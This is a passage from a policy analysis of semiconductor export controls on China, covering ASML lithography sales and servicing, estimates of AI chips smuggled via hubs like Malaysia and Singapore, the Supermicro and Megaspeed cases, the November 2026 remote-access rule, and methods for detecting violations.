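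The machines' relative quality is low for AI chips. Industry insiders cited by the Hindustan Times put the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that are usable, at about 40 per cent when Chinese fabs make advanced chips with older lithography, compared with the usual 80 per cent. Based on yield alone, a DUV machine's quality is about 0.5 relative to the machine it replaces. Each wafer also takes longer because it needs several exposures. If it took twice the machine time, relative quality would fall to 0.25, and a fab would need four DUV machines to replace one.

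These yield figures come from unnamed insiders, and yields tend to rise as a factory gains practice. The minimum size of a chip's features is a firmer limit. David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips further with the tools they have. The CSIS article *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that controls have in effect kept China from going beyond the 7-nanometre generation. For finer chips, the relative quality of the machines China can buy is close to zero, however many it buys.

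Not all of China's DUV machines make AI chips. China also uses them to make 28-nanometre chips for cars and consumer electronics, and it produces about two-thirds of the world's supply of those chips. No public data show how many machines are used for each purpose. An estimate that counts every DUV machine as AI capacity therefore exaggerates the security loss from Dutch sales. It also leaves out a drawback of stopping those sales, which is that the world would have fewer ordinary chips and fewer older memory chips.

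### Servicing

Servicing determines how long the machines already in China stay useful, and it may matter more than new sales. China has about 340 immersion machines and adds about 60 a year. If poor maintenance cut the output of the installed machines by 18 per cent, China would lose about as much capacity as a year's deliveries add. The MATCH Act would restrict both new sales and servicing.

ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate machines, do preventive maintenance and replace parts. Some experts believe all the machines would stop working within a year without this help.

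ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese fabs would stop operating. Most of the field engineers are Chinese and hired locally, so they would still be there if their employers left, and fabs could pay them more to stay. Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine occasionally needs a new laser, usually from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from the Japanese company Gigaphoton. The bill doesn't make clear whether those firms could keep supplying Chinese fabs. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might replace some of the lasers, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copied parts. Even so, ChinaTalk thinks losing ASML's machines could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

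One year is therefore a worst case for the fabs, and the true time could be several times longer. A government could test this estimate by asking ASML how often machines of each model stop for faults that local engineers cannot fix, and which parts the repairs require.

Withdrawing service could also help China learn to build lithography machines. A lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein told the Hindustan Times that ASML's machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own. It could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

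ASML's sales of servicing and upgrades in China came to about €1.4 billion in 2025, calculated by subtracting system sales from its total sales there. This is about a seventh of the total and close to the usually cited figure for service revenue, which IO+ gives as $1 billion to $1.5 billion. A service ban would therefore cost ASML much less than a sales ban. It might also reduce Chinese output more, though that effect is less certain.

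### Evidence of backfilling from company listings

The best statistical evidence of backfilling comes from controls on companies rather than on machines. In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han and colleagues matched the dates on which BIS put 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes on its restricted lists with data on who supplies whom. They compared the suppliers of newly listed companies with similar firms in the same industry, before and after each listing.

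After a Chinese customer was listed, revenue at its suppliers in allied countries rose by 14 to 17 per cent relative to that of comparable firms. Across suppliers in all countries outside the United States, the rise was only 3 to 5 per cent, and the evidence for it was weak. Allied firms may have gained more because their products are closer to the American ones.

This supports the idea that allies' firms fill the gap, but does not show how much of it they fill. The study measures each supplier's total revenue, so some of the increase may have come from other customers. It also covers many industries and mentions ASML only as an example.

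Listed Chinese companies also turned to suppliers at home. They formed about 50 to 60 per cent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than unlisted companies did, and their total number of suppliers did not change measurably. If Chinese firms could have supplied part of what allied firms sold them, the allied sales replaced less of the lost supply than they seem to.

American suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent more than expected after a listing, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all 156 of them. Their revenue fell by more than 8 per cent and their workforce by nearly 7 per cent. Many also stopped selling to Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared the goods would end up with a listed one. Within three years, they had not found new customers at home or in allied countries to make up for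 the lost sales.

The $130 billion is a fall in market value, so it reflects investors' fears about later controls as well as sales already lost. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* relies on the same study for lost revenue, so it is not independent evidence. But allied suppliers gained from the same listings that hurt American ones. This is why American toolmakers press for allies to adopt the same rules, and why a member that complies may resent one that doesn't.

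### Chinese substitutes and toolmakers' research

Opponents of tighter controls argue that such controls will push China to replace foreign tools sooner and deprive Western toolmakers of the money they need to stay ahead. If so, a hold-out's sales would help the regime somewhat by keeping Chinese fabs dependent on foreign machines.

Chinese toolmakers have gained market share. A Bernstein estimate reported in the Hindustan Times puts their share of chipmaking tools sold in China at less than 10 per cent in 2021 and more than 25 per cent in 2026. CSIS gives higher figures, with a rise from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and 40 per cent in etching and deposition. The share is unlikely to have fallen in 2026, so the two sources must be measuring different things, but both show a large increase.

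It is less certain how much of Chinese toolmakers' gains the controls caused. The Chinese government had been promoting local toolmakers since 2014, as part of a chip programme that has cost an estimated $150 billion. CSIS argues that Chinese fabs took little interest in local tools until the controls made them fear losing foreign supplies. The timing is consistent with this, but state pressure and better Chinese tools could also explain part of the gains. CSIS also says that most of the gains are probably in equipment for older generations of chips. For example, the Chinese toolmaker Naura reportedly supplies 60 per cent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre production.

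Lithography is much harder to replace. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that a major Chinese competitor was still unlikely, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'*. He said that people had been predicting one for 25 years, and that losing access to ASML's machines would motivate China more but still leave it with a very long way to go. Fouquet had reason to reassure investors, but he also had reason to warn of imminent Chinese competition, because a warning would have helped ASML's case against the MATCH Act. However, CSIS reports that scientists in Shenzhen have built an EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines. The more important question is whether it can print chips in quantity.

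Continued sales may not keep China dependent on foreign suppliers. According to IO+, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee and sponsors the MATCH Act, told a Dutch newspaper that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out. China already treats self-sufficiency as a national priority, so another restriction may add little to its motivation.

The argument about research budgets is weaker for ASML than for its peers. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, or 14.4 per cent of its sales. If it lost all its Chinese sales and cut research in proportion, the budget would shrink by about €1.4 billion. But it returned €8.5 billion to shareholders that year, so it could have paid for the research by returning less. Without China, its expected revenue for 2026 would still be about €35 billion, more than its total revenue in 2025.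 If demand exceeds capacity in 2027 and 2028, as ASML expects, other customers may buy some of the machines China could not buy, provided they want the same models. Crosignani and colleagues found no such replacement of lost customers, but few of the firms they studied are likely to have had a waiting list like ASML's.

Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend on China for a larger share of their revenue. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese rivals to their etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require. A stricter control on those tools would therefore cost the exporters more than one on lithography, while denying China less. The case for pressing a hold-out country is strongest for lithography, because China has no good substitute and the main supplier can best afford to lose the sales.

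## Estimating diversion and remote use through third countries

A trading hub such as Singapore makes no AI chips, so an analyst has to estimate the loss from how many chips it imports and what happens to them, rather than from what its firms can produce. Smugglers divert some to China, while others stay in local data centres, where Chinese customers use them remotely. Remote use is easier to reverse, because a data centre can close a customer's account, but nobody is likely to recover a server that has reached China.

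### Channels and misleading statistics

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) models two main channels. In one, trading companies buy small lots of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, cloud companies buy large quantities from server makers and re-export part of what they buy. The second is harder for a host government to judge, since a company with a working data centre has a good reason to import chips.

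Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips, so sellers can advertise them. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Sales figures for a hub can be a very poor guide to how many chips enter it. In early 2025 Singapore accounted for about 22 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, but a minister told parliament that physical deliveries there made up less than 1 per cent, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US*. The larger figure is based on where Nvidia sends its bills, so treating it as shipments would overstate the chips entering Singapore more than twentyfold.

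### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of the compute smuggled to China. Its median estimate through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute and 3 per cent of the world's. Epoch AI's figures imply that China got roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and its own factories, so smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's compute at the low end of the interval and more than half at the high end.

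Smugglers have to divert each chip from lawful trade and then sell it to a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the quantity smuggled in two ways, from cases of diversion and from the resale market.

For the first estimate, it listed allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered. In simplified form:

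smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI assumes a median detection rate of 25 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote gives 10 to 60). Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on research into tax evasion, where the rate is about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33 per cent. It set the rate higher than for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deals.

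The assumed detection rate has a very large effect on the result. Epoch AI's median diversion estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, that corresponds to roughly 130,000 that investigators or journalists have found and that really reached China. The same cases would imply a total of only about 165,000 if the true rate were 80 per cent, and 1.3 million if it were 10 per cent. Epoch AI's full interval, 180,000 to 1.6 million, is not much wider than that range.

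It also makes trends hard to interpret. If the United States hires more investigators and they find more cases, the detection rate has probably risen, so the increase in cases doesn't necessarily mean that smuggling has increased.

Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged compute. The Megaspeed figure is based on a gap between the company's imports and a count of its stock, and Epoch AI acknowledges that possibly none of the missing chips went to China. Because two cases dominate the total, it is also questionable to apply a single detection rate to all schemes. If 25 per cent of the trade has been discovered, the undiscovered trade is three times as large, which would require several more schemes on Supermicro's scale or a great many small ones. If large schemes are easier to find, the true total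 could be well below the median estimate.

The resale estimate does not use the detection rate, but it relies on other guesses. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with about 82 per cent of the trade passing through vendors. For example, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips, and dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000. Sales per vendor are by far the least certain input, since the top of the range is almost sixty times the bottom.

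This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two medians are close, but the estimates are not fully independent. Both rely on investigative journalism and may count some of the same chips. For instance, servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China in mid-2025 may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme.

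Epoch AI combined the estimates by averaging simulated results from each, with more weight on diversion. Averaging narrows the interval because the estimates' errors partly cancel. If the two estimates share errors, the published interval is too narrow.

### Comparison with CNAS and ChinaTalk

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* started from that figure and added an estimate for 2025. Comparing these results with Epoch AI's requires keeping chip counts and H100-equivalents apart. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a newer B200 counts as more than two. Epoch AI converted all three estimates to both units:

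| Estimate | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| ChinaTalk, both years | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
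| Epoch AI, both years | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The medians for single years do not add up exactly to those for both years, which is normal for skewed distributions.

Over the two years, Epoch AI's median estimate is 23 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips and 47 per cent higher in H100-equivalents. About half of the second gap therefore comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes more H100s and H200s and fewer A100s in 2024 than ChinaTalk does, and about as many of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips as older ones in 2025. It has some evidence for the 2025 assumption, since the Financial Times described the B200, a Blackwell chip, as the most sought-after model on the Chinese market.

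The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure and Epoch AI took its assumptions about vendors in 2024 from CNAS. Compared with CNAS's estimate, which covers only 2024, ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 implies that the computing power smuggled annually roughly tripled, while the number of chips grew by only about 60 per cent. Epoch AI's figures show much the same pattern, which arose because newer chips made up more of the trade in 2025.

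### Trade records and the Supermicro case

Trade records confirm that diversion happens but capture very little of it. The research group C4ADS (2026) searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS also found Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain about 450 chips, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median chip count.

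C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name explicitly, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The records show routes and some of the buyers, many of whom have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. C4ADS also traced the ownership of Megaspeed and concluded that its ultimate owners may have ties to China, which is weaker than evidence that the company diverted chips.

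Prosecutors have alleged diversion on a much larger scale. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the American company Supermicro: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, and that many of them travelled from the United States through Taiwan and then Southeast Asia to China.

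The $2.5 billion figure is the value of the servers the company bought, though news stories often give it as the value of those diverted. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI infers from other parts of the indictment that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth went there.

A court has accepted only part of this. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin's (2026) *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial is due in March 2027, according to Rubenfeld's (2026) *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial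 delayed after company receives subpoena*. Sun's plea establishes his part in a conspiracy, but not the total number of servers diverted or the guilt of the other two.

Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. According to Fortune (2026), the company announced in August that it had dismissed some employees after an internal investigation.

The case also suggests that hubs are not solely to blame. If the allegations are true, the scheme began with insiders at an American company, and the servers left the United States before any Asian customs officer could have seen them.

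### Remote access before and after November 2026

Until November 2026, the American rules depended on where the chips went and who received them. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company with a Chinese parent, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. Malaysia and Singapore were not among those countries, so a Malaysian company could import Nvidia servers without an American licence and rent them to Alibaba or ByteDance. The supplier would have needed a licence if Alibaba had bought the servers itself, even for use in the same building.

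The amount of compute involved is large but poorly measured. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's one-third estimate for smuggling leaves out rented compute, but it can't be added to the Institute's one-quarter estimate because the two shares are for different dates and are fractions of different totals.

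People in the industry think about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. That figure cannot be converted directly into H100-equivalents because some of the electricity powers ordinary servers.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 bases its licence requirement on who uses the computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the threshold of 12 million TPP applies to one data centre or to several that share resources, and includes access through an intermediary. Chips already abroad can be covered if a data centre starts using them for a Chinese company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule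 covers customers who use the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule could still allow a good deal of Chinese use. BIS will review licence applications case by case, and The Vanguard USA reports an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. How much the rule reduces remote access will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

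Enforcement depends heavily on what data centres know about their customers. Suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners. If the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, stating that after such a refusal the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

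All these duties fall on companies, but American officials will struggle to check the companies' answers without help from host governments. The officials need customs records of chips entering and leaving, laws that make data centres disclose their customers, and permission to inspect. Location technology could show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not who is renting it. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations.

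### Malaysia

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for American AI chips to leave the country, which helps against diversion but not against remote use. Its rules have not required data centres to name their users.

The government is writing disclosure rules. Data centres will have to report their electricity use and the number of imported chips that fall under American controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A separate data centre bill should reach parliament in 2027. The trade ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers in November, so its information may still be incomplete by the February deadline.

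On 1 December Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for a list of companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). The list would help, but Malaysia could also have collected this information itself by requiring importers to register. Johari has also said that he has seen no documents showing that data centre tenants re-exported chips, and that the United States should vet buyers because it produces the technology (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). The lack of documents is a fair reason not to accuse a particular company, but it is weak evidence that no diversion took place, since a government that keeps few records is unlikely to find such documents even if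 chips were diverted.

Malaysia has money at stake because data centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion, more than a third, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The bank CIMB estimates that in a worst case, where data centres stop operating for six months, the new rule could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. That is a modest loss for an economy that grew by 5.5 per cent in the third quarter, but it would fall mostly on a few companies. Many operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and those that only rent out space may not know who uses the servers.

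The government has nonetheless promised to comply with the American rules and to tell data centres not to serve the companies that Washington blacklisted in November.

### Singapore

Singapore says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Its own law follows the lists of the multilateral regimes. It does investigate companies that make false declarations about where servers are going, because that can break Singaporean law regardless of American rules. In February 2025 it charged three people with fraud in a case that prosecutors said involved $390 million of server transactions.

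Prime Minister Lawrence Wong restated the policy on 24 November 2026, the day after Washington moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. He said that Singapore did not enforce American controls but did not want companies to use it as a conduit, and that it was working on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Such a mechanism could suit both governments, because American officials would get information and perhaps access, and Singapore would not have to adopt rules aimed at China.

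Singapore and the United States have shared information poorly with each other. Digital minister Josephine Teo said, in remarks carried by CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, that Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was interested in the same company. Singapore asked Supermicro for information about the servers, received very little, and told American officials about the difficulty. Wong said that Washington had supplied some, but not all, of what Singapore requested. American prosecutors may have had good reasons to protect their own case, but it is hard to accuse a hub of refusing to act when it has asked for evidence and not received it.

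Singapore also has a commercial reason for caution. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going there but exempts companies with American headquarters if they report monthly. Local firms such as Singtel cannot use the exemption. "So two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules," the economist Ramkishen Rajan said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. Singtel expects little effect on its business because its chips mainly serve public agencies and researchers in Singapore. The exemption may matter more to local firms that want to expand, since they would need a US licence for chips that their American competitors can buy without one.

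## Finding violations through trade records, inspections and reporting duties

Officials can look for diverted chips without adding any hardware to them. They would normally start with existing records and turn to secret sources last.

| Method | What it can establish | Who must cooperate | What remains if the host government refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs comparison | Whether goods that left one country arrived in the next, and whether they moved on | Customs offices at both ends | The exporting country's records, and trade data sold by private firms |
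| Sales and resale reports | Who bought the chips and when they changed hands | Chipmakers, server makers and resellers | Reports from American sellers, who must answer to BIS |
| End-use checks | Whether the goods are at the declared address on the day of the visit | The host government and the owner | Visits by the seller, and the threat to cut off supply |
| Notices of refused licences | Whether another government has already turned the buyer down | Other licensing agencies | Notices from the remaining partners |
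| Informants | Intent, forged documents and the people involved | An insider | Almost everything, though the informant may be in danger |
| Intelligence | Hidden owners, plans and routes | Intelligence services | Almost everything, but often in a form no court can use |

### Customs records and sales reports

Each customs office knows only its own part of a shipment's route, so the enforcer has to compare records from different countries. If Taiwan records 1,000 servers leaving for Malaysia and Malaysia records 900 arriving, someone has to account for the other 100. The enforcer then checks Malaysia's own exports to see whether any of the 900 moved on. In its 2025 fraud case, Singapore knew the servers had gone to Malaysia but had to ask Malaysia and the United States whether they had stayed there, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

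False labels defeat this method. Chinese sellers have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, as CNAS notes.

If the host government refuses to help, records in China can still show that chips arrived. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, invoices from China's tax authority showed that a company called Sharetronic had obtained almost 300 servers with banned Nvidia chips and sold them to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million. The invoices did not show where the servers came from, and the Chinese government could close such records to outsiders at any time.

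Sales reports can fill gaps in the route that chips took. BIS can demand these reports from American companies without asking any foreign government, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singapore cloud company. But a chipmaker often sells to a server maker, which sells to someone else. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found Nvidia had undercounted the chips sold to Megaspeed through such partners by 50,000.

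CNAS proposes that BIS use its existing powers to require notice whenever a controlled AI chip is exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. A foreign reseller could ignore this duty, but it would risk losing its supply of chips.

American law also gives sellers little reason to look closely. CNAS notes that exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without proof that the company knew. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS treat a failure to investigate clear warning signs as a knowing violation.

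A company's own ban is a weak substitute for a legal one. Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*, relaying The New York Times, puts the total at more than $800 million between October 2025 and February 2026. Nvidia has not explained these shipments. They were not necessarily illegal, because the ban was voluntary. Nvidia says US officials had told it there was no need to cut Megaspeed off. The Times also found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance.

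### End-use checks

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence, and 1,786 took place after shipment. Export control officers at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of the checks.

The number of these officers is unclear. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* gives 25, from the agency's budget request, while The Atlantic reported about a dozen BIS agents stationed overseas. The second figure may leave out vacant posts or officers who are not special agents. With 25 officers, each would have done about 65 checks in the year, and with 12, about 135. At either rate, an officer would not have time to match tens of thousands of serial numbers in a data centre, and AI chips are only one of the many goods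 that BIS has to check. In June 2025 CNAS counted six officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

Inspection results can be ambiguous. In September 2024, US officials visited a data centre run by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary and found some of the chips still in their boxes, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of New York Times reporting. The officials suspected the chips might be bound for China but had no firm evidence. Inspectors also learn little from a visit about who is using the servers remotely.

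Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Elsewhere, under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, a company whose government blocks a check for 60 days can be put on the Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, the company can be added to the Entity List.

Visits by the seller are less reliable than official ones. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators to look at Megaspeed's hardware, but two of them said they had none of it, according to Stanciuc. Sellers may also visit for reasons other than export enforcement. One smuggler's order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, but Nvidia's staff came to check that the equipment was properly installed, according to a report quoted by Epoch AI.

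### The Megaspeed gap

Customs records and site visits together produced the best-known discrepancy in the chip trade:

136,000 GPUs imported − 86,000 counted on site = 50,000 unaccounted for

The first figure is a minimum. It comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that the company Big Trade Data compiled from Megaspeed's founding in 2023 to November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. The second is approximate and comes from Nvidia's visits. The gap is about 37 per cent of the recorded imports, which is too large to ignore but has several possible explanations.

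| Possible explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| The chips arrived after the count | Dates of deliveries and visits |
| The chips were in warehouses | A count of the warehouses by serial number |
| Servers moved between Malaysia and Indonesia, and both countries recorded an import | Export records from both countries |
| Megaspeed lawfully resold or returned the chips | Invoices, and a count at the new owner's site |
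| Someone diverted the chips to China | Matching serial numbers in China, or records of onward shipments |

Timing alone could explain a sizable part of the gap, which falls to about 32,500 if Nvidia finished counting before the 17,544 GB300s arrived in November 2025.

The two totals are also hard to reconcile. More than half of the imports were from Nvidia's Blackwell line, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips on site. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, over 60,000 Blackwells were missing, which is more than the whole gap between the totals. Nvidia would also have counted more older chips than Megaspeed had imported. Either the customs total leaves out many older chips or the share refers to their value. An investigator would have to find out which before treating 50,000 as a reliable figure.

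Nvidia said that it had also checked separate warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China, but it would not say whether the quantities in those warehouses matched the gap. Its undercount of sales through partners was also 50,000, but that figure came from comparing different records and may not involve the same chips.

Later evidence has not resolved the matter. Reuters obtained 110 Megaspeed contracts, orders and financing agreements worth $13.3 billion, but these documents do not prove that anyone shipped chips illegally to China or that Chinese companies used them remotely, according to Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia*. Megaspeed denies breaking the law and has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*. Business Today's *US launches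 criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce and Justice departments announced no charges against the company when they described their investigation in November 2026.

The Megaspeed case shows that detecting a problem is not enough. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024. In June 2025, its agents carried out an on-site check with the Singaporean authorities and interviewed a Megaspeed executive, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Commerce did not blacklist the company until 17 months later. In the meantime, Megaspeed imported at least another $787 million of chips. Officials could have asked for serial numbers and restricted new sales until they received them, without first proving diversion.

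### Sharing refusals between governments

A buyer that one government turns down can try a supplier in another country. Several proposals would make this harder.

The simplest reporting duty is for governments to tell each other when they refuse a licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement already has a weak version of this for goods on its lists. For its more sensitive dual-use items, a member must also report, if only afterwards, when it approves a deal essentially identical to one that another member refused in the previous three years. The EU's dual-use regulation is stricter and requires a government to consult the one that issued the refusal before approving such a deal, though it may still approve it. Wassenaar's duties don't cover chips and machines that members control only on national lists, so a group that applies compute controls would need its own agreement.

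A stricter version would forbid members to approve an export that another member has refused. A hold-out with a large export business is unlikely to accept this, because it would give every other member a veto over its sales, so mandatory consultation is more realistic.

Neither version would help much where one member's rules are narrower. If a DUV machine needs no Dutch licence, Dutch officials have no application to refuse. Strict controls also produce few notices, because companies seldom apply under a presumption of denial. Sharing refusals is most useful when members control the same items but some license them more leniently.

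A common list of suspect buyers would avoid both problems, but governments would have to agree on how much proof a listing needs. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion when it listed Megaspeed and six other companies, but did not find that any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary was among the seven, called that listing erroneous and promised a legal challenge (The Business Times, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*). Allies might find it easier to share a warning list that leads to closer checks than a list of banned companies.

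Governments could also publish how many licences they approve and refuse, with quantities and destinations. Outsiders could then spot lenient licensing without waiting for a leak or for a committee chairman to release the information, as happened in Washington in November. BIS already publishes some figures, such as the 16 new licences it granted for Entity List companies in the last three quarters of fiscal year 2025. Publishing only totals usually keeps individual firms' sales confidential, but not where there is only one exporter, so Dutch figures for lithography would in effect reveal ASML's sales.

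### Informants and intelligence

Large smuggling schemes need many people to place orders, forge papers and move servers, and any of them could report the scheme. A Taiwanese case from August 2026 over an alleged plan to smuggle 74 Blackwell servers to China has nine defendants, including an Nvidia employee, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

CNAS recommends paying informants, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for reports of financial fraud. CNAS says the SEC programme has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Senators from both parties introduced a bill in April 2025 to create a similar programme for export controls. CNAS also recommends letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. Informants can supply evidence of intent, which customs records lack, without the host government's consent.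 However, informants in China risk punishment by the Chinese security services.

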